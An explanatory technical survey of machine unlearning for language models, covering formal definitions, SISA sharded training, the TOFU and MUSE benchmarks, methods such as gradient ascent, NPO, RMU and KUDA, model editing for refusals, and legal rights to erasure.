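Forgetting is harder to check than an edit. Anyone can check an edit by asking the model for the new answer, but a request to forget doesn't specify what the model should do instead. Suppose a woman asks a company to make its language model forget her home address. The company could aim for the model it would have if it had never trained on her data, or for a model that cannot produce her address at all. A model can meet one of these aims without meeting the other.

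### Exact, approximate and knowledge unlearning

Exact unlearning takes the first aim literally: unlearning the forget set $D_f$ must be equivalent to retraining on the retain set $D_r$ alone. If $A$ is the training procedure, $U$ the unlearning procedure and $D$ all the data, the definition by Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, requires that for every set $M$ of possible models,

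$$P\big(U(A(D),D_f)\in M\big)=P\big(A(D_r)\in M\big).$$

Forgetting is a property of the unlearning procedure. Nobody can confirm it by inspecting one finished model, because different datasets can produce the same weights, and training twice on the same dataset can produce different ones.

Approximate unlearning allows a stated difference between the two distributions. A common form, borrowed from a privacy technique called differential privacy, requires

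$$P\big(U(A(D),D_f)\in M\big)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(A(D_r)\in M\big)+\delta,$$

and the same with the two probabilities exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, unlearning is exact. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, no outcome can be more than about 11% more probable under one procedure than under the other.

Hardly any method for large language models comes with such numbers. Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all the proofs concern older kinds of model, such as classifiers, and depend on assumptions that real implementations don't always meet. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses a looser definition, which requires the unlearned model's outputs to be as close as possible to those of a retrained model. This sets no limit on the remaining difference, so even the best available method could be far from the goal.

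Knowledge unlearning aims to stop a model from using a piece of information, such as the woman's address, even if the model learned it from pages that nobody has identified. Qiu and colleagues call a request to forget everything about a person, a book or a capability "entity-level". They consider such requests much harder to meet than requests to forget particular texts, because what a model knows about one entity is connected to what it knows about others.

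### Training in separable shards

The best-known route to exact unlearning is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Bourtoule and colleagues set out four steps:

1. Divide the training data at random into shards, and train a separate model on each without any exchange between them.
2. Divide each shard into slices. Train on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, saving a copy of the weights before adding each slice.
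3. To make a prediction, run all the models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.
4. To delete a document, find its shard and slice, go back to the copy saved before that slice, and retrain from there without the document.

Because no other model ever saw the document, this removes its influence completely.

With $S$ shards, deleting one document requires retraining on only $1/S$ of the data. Slicing each shard saves less. If there are $R$ slices and the document is in the last one, retraining that shard is $(R+1)/2$ times as fast, but if it is in the first, slicing saves nothing. The average retraining time over all positions falls by a factor of $3R/(2R+1)$, which is always below 1.5.

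The savings also shrink when requests arrive together, because they fall on different shards. Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on image and purchase data with 20 shards of 50 slices each. The table lists the expected number of affected shards if $n$ requests fall at random, which is $20(1-0.95^n)$.

| Dataset | Requests | Shards affected | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
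| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 6.7 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 18 | 12.1 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 39 | 17.3 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The accuracy loss on ImageNet is large because each model learns a hard task from a twentieth of the data. Starting every model from one already trained on other images reduced the loss to about 2 points, but the guarantee then doesn't cover those other images.

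This exception matters a lot for language models because they learn most of what they know in their first, very expensive training run. According to Qiu and colleagues, existing versions of SISA for language models mainly cover the later training of a base model, and some divide up only small added components to save storage. A company could use these versions to unlearn a customer's email from its fine-tuning data, but not a web page that the base model learned from. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, conclude that SISA is rarely practical for modern language models because it needs a special training process and much more storage.

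*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that SISA's guarantee also requires deletion requests not to depend on the models already released. People may well ask for deletion because of what a released model produced about them. Their requests then depend partly on how the data was divided, and the remaining shards no longer look like a fresh random division.

### Where the definitions disagree

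Suppose the company deletes the woman's own web page and retrains the model from scratch. This is exact unlearning of that page. If a thousand other pages give her address, the retrained model will still be able to output it.

Bogen and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. The image model CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. These pictures include no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings of Mickey Mouse, but they include personal photographs in which he appears. The model can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse.

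A model can also infer a fact that no document states. In another of their examples, one training text mentions that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model can combine them to infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. Deleting documents that state this conclusion can't prevent the inference, because no such documents exist. Users can also supply part of the information, for example by giving a person's age and address and asking about their likely health. The model may then make a good guess based on what it learned about similar people.

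A model that answers "I don't know" may satisfy neither definition. A model that had never seen the woman's address would have no special reason to refuse the question and might invent an address instead, so a consistent refusal can distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained one. Refusal also doesn't show that the address is gone, because the model may still be able to use it when asked differently. Ren, Xing and colleagues classify training a model to refuse as suppression.

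| What the company does | Equivalent to training without the forget set? | Is the address unusable? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains without her page, but other pages give the address | Yes | No |
| Retrains without any page that gives it, but the model can infer it | Yes | No |
| Trains the model to answer "I don't know" | No | Not necessarily |
| Makes the model forget her whole town | No | Perhaps, but with much other knowledge |

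### TOFU: comparing a model with one that never learned

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), made it practical to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one by inventing the knowledge to be forgotten. They had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, then fine-tuned two existing language models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. The three unlearning tasks are to forget 2, 10 and 20 of the authors. For each task, they fine-tuned a reference model on only the remaining authors, which takes little time because it doesn't repeat the base model's original training.

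The comparison uses a measure called the truth ratio. One question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of it along with five false answers in the same style, such as romance. If $\tilde a$ is the paraphrase, $a'_1,\dots,a'_5$ are the false answers, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, the truth ratio for a question $q$ is

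$$R(q)=\frac{\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}P(a'_j\mid q)^{1/|a'_j|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

The exponents keep long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. If the false answers average 0.2 and the paraphrase scores 0.5, the ratio is 0.4, which means the model scores the true answer higher than the false ones. Using a paraphrase prevents a model from passing just because it has lost the exact wording it learned.

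The last step compares all the truth ratios of the unlearned model on the forget set with those of the reference model. Let $F_u(r)$ and $F_{\text{ref}}(r)$ be the shares of questions on which each model's truth ratio is at most $r$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between them,

$$D_{KS}=\max_r\big|F_u(r)-F_{\text{ref}}(r)\big|,$$

and calculates how often a gap at least this large would arise by chance if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This probability, the p-value, is the forget-quality score. For a Llama-2-7B model that had learned all the authors and had not unlearned any, the score on the 20-author task was about $2\times10^{-19}$.

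#### What a high score shows

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced a widely used unlearning method, treats a score above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting. Such a score means only that the test found no clear difference between the models. It is weaker evidence on smaller tasks, where the test can miss larger differences. By the usual approximation, a gap of up to about 0.30 passes at this threshold on the smallest task, which has two authors and 40 questions. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the limit is about 0.10.

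The test also compares the two collections of ratios as a whole, so a model that remembers one author well and suppresses another too strongly could still produce a similar overall spread. The score covers only the probabilities of prepared answers to known questions, so it can't rule out that other prompts or further training would bring the knowledge back.

A high forget quality score does not mean that the model still works, so Maini and colleagues also report model utility, which combines nine results on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. Model utility is a harmonic mean, so one result near zero pulls down the whole score. None of the four simple methods they tested reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the task of forgetting two authors, even after ten passes through the forget set. Some models reached high forget quality on the larger tasks, but they had become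 unusable. One answered a question about an author's career with a few sensible words followed by "running running running".

The forget quality score can usefully penalise excessive forgetting. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), further training sometimes lowered the score after it had peaked, probably because the model had begun to avoid the right answers more strongly than a model that never learned them would.

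The reference model may be imperfect. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) warns that text written by GPT-4 may leak information, so a model could answer some questions without having been trained on the authors concerned. Maini and colleagues had seen a related problem in their first draft, where most authors were born between 1970 and 1980 and wrote books with words like "echoes" and "whispers" in their titles. They then chose each author's birthplace, genre and other details in advance to make the biographies more varied.

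TOFU remains in wide use. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for language models, and *TULIP* (2026) applies the same score to a second benchmark, about invented contracts. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) tests a series of deletion requests and calculates the score over all of them, so a method loses points if the model again recalls authors it had already forgotten.

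TOFU avoids the hardest part of unlearning because its fictional authors appear in no other text. Deleting one author's 20 questions and answers from the training data removes nearly everything a model could know about that author. For real people, the developer first has to find the relevant data, and removing it may still leave the knowledge in the model.

### "Who's Harry Potter"

In "Who's Harry Potter?" (2023), Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books. This meant forgetting an entity that also appears all over the internet, in reviews, film summaries and fan fiction.

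According to Lizzo and Heck, Eldan and Russinovich first trained a second copy of the model further on the books. They compared its predictions with the original model's to identify the words most closely tied to the stories. They then replaced distinctive expressions with generic ones, worked out what a model unfamiliar with the books might predict at each point, and fine-tuned the original model on those predictions. Afterwards, the model recalled much less of the books when prompted.

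However, according to Maini and colleagues, a 2023 test by Shi and colleagues showed that the method had not completely removed information about Harry Potter. The model therefore did not meet the standard of knowledge unlearning. The model is harder to judge by the other standard because no Llama 2 model trained without the books was available for comparison. Such a model could probably still identify Harry Potter from everything else written about him, so removing all information about him would also have been the wrong result by that standard.

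Maini and colleagues question what it would mean to forget someone so famous, and expect erasure requests to come mostly from people who appear in only a few documents. What a model should forget also depends on the purpose of the request. US copyright protects the wording of a novel but not the facts and ideas in it, so a publisher's complaint about copied passages would not require a model to forget which school Harry Potter attends.

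### Removing data, suppressing outputs and obeying the law

Bogen and colleagues argue that researchers and policymakers often confuse three aims: removing data from a model's training, suppressing certain outputs, and meeting a legal duty. They show that achieving one doesn't guarantee the others.

Removing the data can sometimes be enough to meet the duty. If a person objects that a company used her data without consent, retraining without the data may resolve her objection, even if the model can still infer things about her from data that others agreed to share. But the company has to decide what counts as her data. For an image model, this could mean only portraits of her, or also family photographs and pictures in which she appears in the background.

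In other cases the law may require only suppression. In 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google had to remove certain links from the results of searches for a person's name in the EU versions of its search engine, but not in all versions worldwide. The ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. A filter on a model's output works similarly, though it may need to keep the information it hides in order to recognise it.

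Sometimes neither removal nor suppression achieves what the law requires or the public wants. No formula determines when two works are similar enough to infringe copyright, so a filter can't apply the legal test reliably. For example, a parody of Spiderman may be lawful while a close copy is not. Removing hazardous knowledge may not prevent misuse, because dangerous instructions can follow from ordinary school chemistry, and a user can paste missing information into the prompt. Removing all of chemistry would prevent some misuse but make the model useless to chemistry students.

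They recommend judging whether a company made reasonable efforts, since perfect results are unlikely. This standard is sensible for a service whose operator can keep improving its filters. It offers less protection when a developer publishes the weights, since people who download them can run the model without filters.

The argument is mostly conceptual, and its main point would hold even if methods improved. Even perfect removal of a document would leave the facts that other documents state. The claim that unlearning techniques are unlikely to improve much soon is a prediction that new experiments could prove wrong.

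### The right to erasure

As Ren, Xing and colleagues summarise, the right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies, for example, when an organisation no longer needs the personal data, processed them unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. An organisation that made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others who process the data about the request. Exceptions include legal obligations and some research.

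The article doesn't mention machine learning models. It clearly covers a stored training file that contains the woman's address, but whether it covers the weights depends on whether they contain personal data. European regulators have disagreed about this. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data, so people can make erasure requests about a system's inputs and outputs but not about the model itself.

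The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, rejected such a general answer in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, and said that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract training data about a person or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The Board also said that authorities can respond to unlawful training by ordering a company to erase data or, if proportionate, the model itself.

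In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has also used deleting whole models as a remedy for improperly obtained data. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90. Bogen and colleagues report that the state's regulators also treat inferences about a person as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile.

For the woman with the published address, the Board's test is closer to knowledge unlearning than to exact unlearning, because it depends on whether someone could still get her data out of the model. A company that retrained without her page could still fail the test if the address appeared elsewhere in the training data. If a company only taught its model to refuse, it would have to show that other ways of asking were very unlikely to reveal the address. If it had also published the weights, it would have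 to show the same for direct attacks on them.

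## How unlearning methods work

Most unlearning methods train a finished model further, using a loss that falls as the model gets worse at reproducing the forget set. The simplest loss, gradient ascent, makes the model forget but soon wrecks its other abilities too. Researchers have since developed losses that each fix a fault in an earlier one.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent is ordinary training on the forget set with the sign of the loss reversed. This is meant to roughly undo what the model learned from those texts.

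Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, such as the street name in the woman's address. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to that token's logit is $1-p$. In normal training, $p$ approaches 1, so $1-p$ shrinks and training slows down by itself. In gradient ascent, $p$ approaches 0, so $1-p$ grows towards 1. Gradient ascent therefore pushes the logit down hardest when the model has already forgotten the street name, and it does not slow down by itself.

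*Negative Preference Optimization* calls the result "catastrophic collapse". In its tests on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, forget quality rose briefly and then fell sharply, while model utility quickly dropped to zero. When the task was to forget two authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step. A developer could try to stop training at the peak, but its timing varied with no clear pattern. Finding the peak also requires a retrained reference model, which a developer with a real erasure request usually doesn't have.

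Gradient ascent also makes words unrelated to the target knowledge less probable. Qiu and colleagues point out that such words typically make up much of a forget set. A sentence that gives the woman's address, for example, also contains words like "lives" and "near". Some methods therefore apply the loss only to selected tokens or weight tokens differently.

### Adding a retain loss

An obvious repair is to keep training the model on texts it should remember. If $x$ is a prompt and $y$ its continuation, the combined loss is

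$$L(\vartheta)=\mathbb E_{D_f}\big[\log P_\vartheta(y\mid x)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{D_r}\big[\log P_\vartheta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This method is called gradient difference. A variant replaces the second term with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and the original model's predictions on the retain set.

In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much such terms help when making Llama-2-7B forget the answers to 40 questions about real-world facts. They scored its answers by ROUGE-1, the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. The original model scored 0.82. After gradient ascent, the model scored zero on both the questions it was meant to forget and those it should have kept. With gradient difference, it scored 0.30 on the questions it was meant to forget and 0.62 on the others. The Kullback–Leibler variant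 did not help, as the model again scored zero on both.

A retain loss limits the damage but doesn't remove its cause, because the first term still has no lower bound. In the TOFU tests, gradient ascent with a retain loss collapsed in much the same way as gradient ascent alone. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also argue in *KUDA* that if the forgetting and retaining steps point in opposite directions, changing $\lambda$ only changes their relative lengths, and the conflict remains.

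### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forgetting term itself. It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO) by treating each text in the forget set as a rejected answer and dropping the preferred one. Let $r$ be the text's current probability divided by its original probability:

$$r=\frac{P_\vartheta(y\mid x)}{P_\theta(y\mid x)},\qquad L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_{D_f}\big[\log(1+r^\beta)\big].$$

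The constant $\beta$ is positive. As $r$ approaches zero, the loss also approaches zero and can't fall any further. Differentiating the loss gives the same gradient as in gradient ascent, multiplied for each text by a weight:

$$w=\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}.$$

The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as the text becomes less probable.

| Current probability relative to the original ($r$) | Gradient ascent | NPO, $\beta=0.1$ | NPO, $\beta=1$ |
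|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 1 | 0.18 | $2\times10^{-10}$ |

With a very small $\beta$, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. With a large $\beta$, NPO almost stops changing the model after a modest drop in probability.

In a long text, modest drops in each token's probability can produce a ratio of $10^{-10}$, because $r$ is a product over all the tokens. A 50-token answer reaches it when each token's probability falls to about 63% of its original value, while a 10-token address reaches it only when each falls to a tenth. NPO's updates therefore shrink sooner on long texts than on short ones. A later variant, SimNPO, adjusts for length.

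A rough calculation shows how much the weight slows the process. Let $s=-\log r$ be the drop in the text's log-probability, and suppose that each step of gradient ascent increases it by a constant $c$. After $t$ steps, $s=ct$. Under NPO, the weight reduces each step, so

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\frac{2c}{1+e^{\beta s}}.$$

With $c=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, NPO's drop is about 29 after 100 steps and 53 after 1,000, compared with 100 and 1,000 for gradient ascent. In the long run, NPO's drop grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. *Negative Preference Optimization* proves a result of this kind for a simple classifier whose forget examples barely overlap, but not for a language model.

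#### Results on TOFU

The experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat and ten passes through the forget set. No baseline reached the forget-quality threshold of 0.05 when forgetting 10 or 20 authors. For 20 authors, only NPO with a retain loss passed it while keeping most of the model's utility. The comparison used each method's best result during training, which favours unstable methods like gradient ascent, so NPO's lead in ordinary use is probably larger.

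The retain loss also improved forgetting, which NPO's developers had not expected. Forget quality rose as they increased the retain loss's weight from 0 to 2, then fell as they increased it to 5. They suspect the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. The model then gives a fluent wrong answer, as a model that never learned about the author might. Models trained instead to say "I don't know" often also refused commonsense questions.

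NPO also worked on much larger forget sets, but only after tuning. When the task was to forget half of the authors, forget quality was about 0.001 with the standard weights and above the 0.05 threshold with a retain weight of 5. With a weight of 12, NPO passed the threshold even when forgetting 90% of the authors. But at that weight, much of the objective is ordinary training on the 20 remaining authors, so the result is weaker evidence about forgetting than one might expect from the size of the forget set.

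### RMU: redirecting hidden states

NPO lowers the probability of particular texts. This suits a request to remove an address, but a model can express hazardous knowledge in more ways than any forget set can contain. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method from 2024, instead changes the hidden states that hazardous text produces.

RMU draws a random vector $u$ once and keeps it fixed. Let $h_\vartheta(x)$ be the hidden state at a chosen layer of the model in training, and $h_\theta(x)$ the hidden state at the same place in the original model. The loss is

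$$L_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb E_{D_f}\lVert h_\vartheta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{D_r}\lVert h_\vartheta(x)-h_\theta(x)\rVert^2 .$$

The first term pushes hidden states on hazardous text towards $cu$, where $c$ sets the vector's length. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, holds hidden states on ordinary text in place.

Suppose that hidden states have only two coordinates and $cu=(3,\,4)$. Before training, one hazardous sentence produces the state $(1,\,5)$ and another produces $(6,\,-2)$. If training succeeds completely, both produce $(3,\,4)$, so this state no longer gives the later layers any information about which sentence the model is processing. In practice, training only moves the states closer to $cu$.

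The first term also avoids the runaway behaviour of gradient ascent, which only moves the model away from the old text. RMU gives the hidden state a target, and the term's gradient with respect to that state, $2(h_\vartheta(x)-cu)$, shrinks to zero as the state reaches the target. Because the target is random and has no useful meaning, the model may produce incoherent text about a hazardous subject where a user would expect a polite refusal.

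RMU changes only some of the layers, and its developers chose them by trial and error.

### WMDP: testing for hazardous knowledge

Researchers introduced RMU together with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model that guesses gets about 25% right. The aim is to lower accuracy on WMDP to that level without lowering it on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects.

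In the version of WMDP that Fang and colleagues used, the forget set contains texts on biosecurity and cybersecurity from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and GitHub, a site for sharing program code. The retain set comes from Wikipedia. There is no retrained reference model because hazardous knowledge is spread across the whole training data. WMDP therefore tests whether a model can still use this knowledge, without comparing it to a model that never learned it.

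A model may score 25% because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge but cannot use it on questions in this form. A score far below 25% would suggest that the model has the knowledge, since it has to recognise right answers to avoid them consistently.

#### A later method on the same principle

KUDA, proposed by Fang and colleagues, also changes hidden states. It makes the direction of each hidden state on the forget set less similar to its original direction, rather than moving the state toward a random target. It also projects each training step onto directions that the retained texts hardly use, much as AlphaEdit does for edits. This removes the part of the step that would most harm retained knowledge, and so deals with the conflict that a retain weight cannot resolve.

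KUDA uses causal tracing, averaged over 1,000 facts, to choose which layers to change. Hase and colleagues had found that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit or erase a fact, which casts doubt on this method. But their finding was mainly about differences between individual facts, so it may apply less to KUDA's averages.

Fang and colleagues report that the method removed nearly all of the target knowledge on WMDP and reduced general performance by only 1.7%. They started from Zephyr-7B and also applied the method to two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

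They also compared several methods on MUSE, a benchmark that does have reference models. In one part, a model must forget passages from the Harry Potter books but keep what it learned from a fan encyclopedia. In the other, it must forget some BBC news articles and keep others. The table shows how much of the text it was meant to forget each model still reproduces, and how well it answers questions about that text and the material it was meant to keep.

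| Model | Books: text reproduced | Books: forgotten facts | Books: retained facts | News: text reproduced | News: forgotten facts | News: retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.6 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 58.4 | 63.4 | 55.0 |
| Reference | 14.4 | 28.9 | 74.4 | 20.8 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 11.0 | 24.0 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 31.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 20.1 | 27.7 | 44.8 | 7.6 | 54.6 | 41.3 |
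| RMU | 7.0 | 30.9 | 58.4 | 18.1 | 32.3 | 39.0 |
| KUDA | 0.1 | 26.7 | 62.0 | 8.7 | 0.3 | 53.1 |

On the book data, each later method preserved more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep than the method before it. That pattern did not hold on the news data, where RMU preserved slightly less of this knowledge than NPO did. NPO also left in place most of the news facts it was meant to remove.

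KUDA kept the most in both cases, but its score of 0.3 on forgotten news facts is too low by the standard of exact unlearning. The reference model, trained without those articles, scored 33.3, presumably because it could work out or guess some answers. KUDA's score suggests that it blocked these answers too. MUSE counts any score below the reference as complete forgetting, so it does not penalise such low scores.

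MUSE also tests whether an outsider can tell that a model was trained on the texts it was meant to forget. The ideal score is zero, and the original news model scored 99.8. RMU only reduced the score to 93.8, although its answers about the forgotten articles were almost exactly like the reference model's, while KUDA reduced it to 20.1.

Fang and colleagues ran all these comparisons themselves, and one of their summary figures is hard to match with their data. They report a 3.1% loss of utility for KUDA on MUSE, but its score for retained facts from the books fell from 67.0 to 62.0, a loss of 7.5%. Their 1.7% figure for WMDP may likewise depend on how they calculated it.

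### Editing a model to refuse

An editor can also be used for unlearning if the new answer reveals nothing. For the question "Where does she live?", the new answer could be "I don't have that information". This approach gives the model a definite target, which gradient ascent lacks. The approach works only if the requester can list the questions that should get this answer and a refusal is an acceptable result.

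Li and colleagues tested this with five editors on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They used the 40 real-world facts, which the models had learned in their original training, and 20 questions about invented contracts, on which they had first fine-tuned the models. Each cell below gives the ROUGE-1 score on forgotten questions (lower is better), then on retained questions (higher is better).

| Method | Real facts, Llama | Real facts, Mistral | Contracts, Llama | Contracts, Mistral |
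|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.69 | 0.27 / 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
| DPO towards "I don't know" | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.06 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.36 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |

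Li and colleagues conclude that WISE and AlphaEdit are strong baselines, especially for knowledge from a model's original training. The results for real facts on Llama support this. AlphaEdit was also the most robust to rewording there, with its score on forgotten questions rising only to 0.14, compared with 0.42 for gradient difference. But on Mistral, gradient difference removed more of the targeted knowledge than AlphaEdit and preserved somewhat less of the rest, while WISE damaged most of the knowledge that was supposed to be kept. On the contracts, WISE and AlphaEdit both did worse overall than gradient difference.

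The comparison also leaves out NPO and RMU, so it shows at most that editing can compete with simple unlearning methods. However, gradient difference had the advantage of a retain set, which the editing methods did not use.

ROME and MEMIT broke the model when Li and colleagues applied them directly, as they do in other long series of edits. Unlike ordinary edits, many requests to forget can share one answer, so Li and colleagues joined several questions into one prompt with a single refusal, which reduced 80 edits to 16. They scored each method by adding the retained score to one minus the forgotten score, for a maximum of 2. With the combined prompts, ROME scored 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63, close to AlphaEdit at 1.64 and gradient difference at 1.60.

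A model can get a low ROUGE-1 score without refusing properly. AlphaEdit sometimes produced strange tokens, which count as perfect forgetting because they share no words with the right answer. To get better refusals, Li and colleagues had the model write a refusal for each question that mentioned the person or thing asked about. Twenty human raters found that the new refusals fitted the questions better. They also found AlphaEdit's answers more trustworthy, but WISE's slightly less so.

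#### Which answer to put in its place

Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether the choice of new answer matters. They used TOFU's task of forgetting 20 authors, which takes 400 edits, and tried three kinds of answer:

- The word "dummy", which carries no information.
- A wrong answer in the same style as the right one, such as a cookbook title in place of an author's book on leadership.
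- An evasive answer written by GPT-4, which mentions the topic but gives no information about the author.

Only two of the nine combinations of editor and answer passed the forget-quality threshold of 0.05. ROME with "dummy" scored 0.121, but model utility fell to 0.153, compared with 0.614 for the reference model. With the other two kinds of answer, the model edited by ROME gave no output for many questions. IKE, which puts edits in the prompt, scored 0.249 with wrong answers and kept a utility of 0.473. None of the four older unlearning methods in the comparison passed the threshold.

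The IKE result is less impressive than it looks. Hossain and Kagal took the wrong answers from the list of false answers that TOFU uses to calculate forget quality. Putting one in the prompt makes it more probable, which directly affects the score. IKE also leaves the original knowledge in the weights.

WISE kept its utility near 0.61 but hardly forgot anything, which seems to contradict its good results on real facts in *Editing as Unlearning*. This happened because the version that Hossain and Kagal used did not apply its edits while generating text, so the model still gave almost exactly the answers it was meant to forget.

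These results support using editing to suppress a short list of answers, but not to remove all of a model's knowledge about 20 people, let alone about a subject like biosecurity, where nobody can list all the questions in advance.

### How changes spread to related knowledge

A request to forget one fact also raises the question of what should happen to related facts. Luo and colleagues compared how the effects of editing and unlearning spread. They write both as one objective, a target loss plus penalties for other changes. The two differ only in the answer probabilities $q(\cdot\mid x)$ that the requester wants for a question $x$: $q$ favours the new answer in editing and is neutral between answers in unlearning. This objective describes refusals and similar targets well, but it fits gradient ascent badly because gradient ascent has no target $q$ to approach.

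#### Questions at three levels

Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o to build structured data about biology, economics, history and physics. For each subject, they wrote questions around one fact, such as the discovery of the DNA double helix in 1953. They divided these into root questions about the general concept, intermediate questions about its role in the field, and leaf questions about specific details or applications. They tested a fact by asking about it directly, in reverse, through several steps, in a longer context, amid conflicting claims, or in comparison with another answer.

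Researchers applied AlphaEdit and an unlearning method called ReLearn to 13 models with between 1 billion and 123 billion weights, using 1 to 10,000 training examples. Unlike the usual kind of unlearning, their version trains the model to keep a replacement fact, for example that a discovery was made in 1955. It therefore resembles editing more than it resembles their own formulation of unlearning, which has a neutral target.

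#### Over-spreading and under-spreading

Their main conclusion is that editing tends to spread too far, changing related knowledge that should stay the same, while unlearning tends not to spread far enough, leaving related traces of the old fact. The table gives the percentage of failures of each type in open-ended answers.

| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| The old fact remains | 20 | 35 |
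| Related facts change by mistake | 35 | 15 |
| The model gives contradictory answers | 30 | 12 |
| Unrelated knowledge gets worse | 18 | 10 |
| The model follows instructions less well | 22 | 18 |
| The model invents more | 5 | 4 |

For example, changing the year for DNA might also change the year the model gives for the discovery of RNA. After unlearning, the model was more likely to keep giving 1953.

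This table is better evidence for the difference than the paper's numerical measures of spreading. Luo and colleagues estimate under-spreading in unlearning as the model's accuracy on related multi-step questions, and over-spreading in editing as one minus that accuracy. If accuracy were 78% after both methods, unlearning would get 78% for under-spreading and editing 22% for over-spreading, even though the models did equally well. The paper is also inconsistent about where editing over-spreads most, which is at the higher levels according to the introduction but at the lower levels according to the results section.

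The model also failed to learn many of the updates. After AlphaEdit training with 1,000 leaf examples, Llama-3-8B chose the correct answer to 25% of economics questions, 17% of biology and physics questions, and 4% of history questions. Guessing would give 25%. The scores are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each is based on only 24 questions, so one answer can move a score by about four points. When the model has barely learned a change, it is hard to tell how far that change has spread.

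The damage to other subjects is clearer in some cases. After AlphaEdit with one intermediate-level biology training example, Llama-3.2-1B still answered 44% of questions on other subjects correctly. With 100 examples, it answered 23% correctly, no better than guessing.

Luo and colleagues describe unlearning as more cautious than editing because it better preserved knowledge of other subjects. But they also call it "inherently more disruptive", based on their tests with several facts. In those tests, accuracy on the first fact fell only from 55.0% to 53.5% after five sequential edits, compared with 54.2% to 27.2% after five rounds of unlearning. Both descriptions could be right if one round of unlearning does little harm but the harm builds up over repeated rounds, as it does with ROME edits.

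## Whether unlearned knowledge is removed or only hidden

A model that no longer gives the woman's address may have lost it or may still store it. The practical difference is how much effort it takes to get the address back. If a reworded question or a little further training is enough, the unlearning method has only suppressed the address. If recovery takes as much work as teaching the address to a model that never had it, the method has removed it.

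Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. They start with a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If $Y$ is the right answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, removal requires

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0 .$$

The mutual information $I$ is zero only when the two quantities give no information about each other. The unlearned weights would then look the same if the right answer had been 1949, apart from the usual chance variation between training runs. Nobody can calculate $I$ for a real model, so researchers estimate it by trying to recover the fact.

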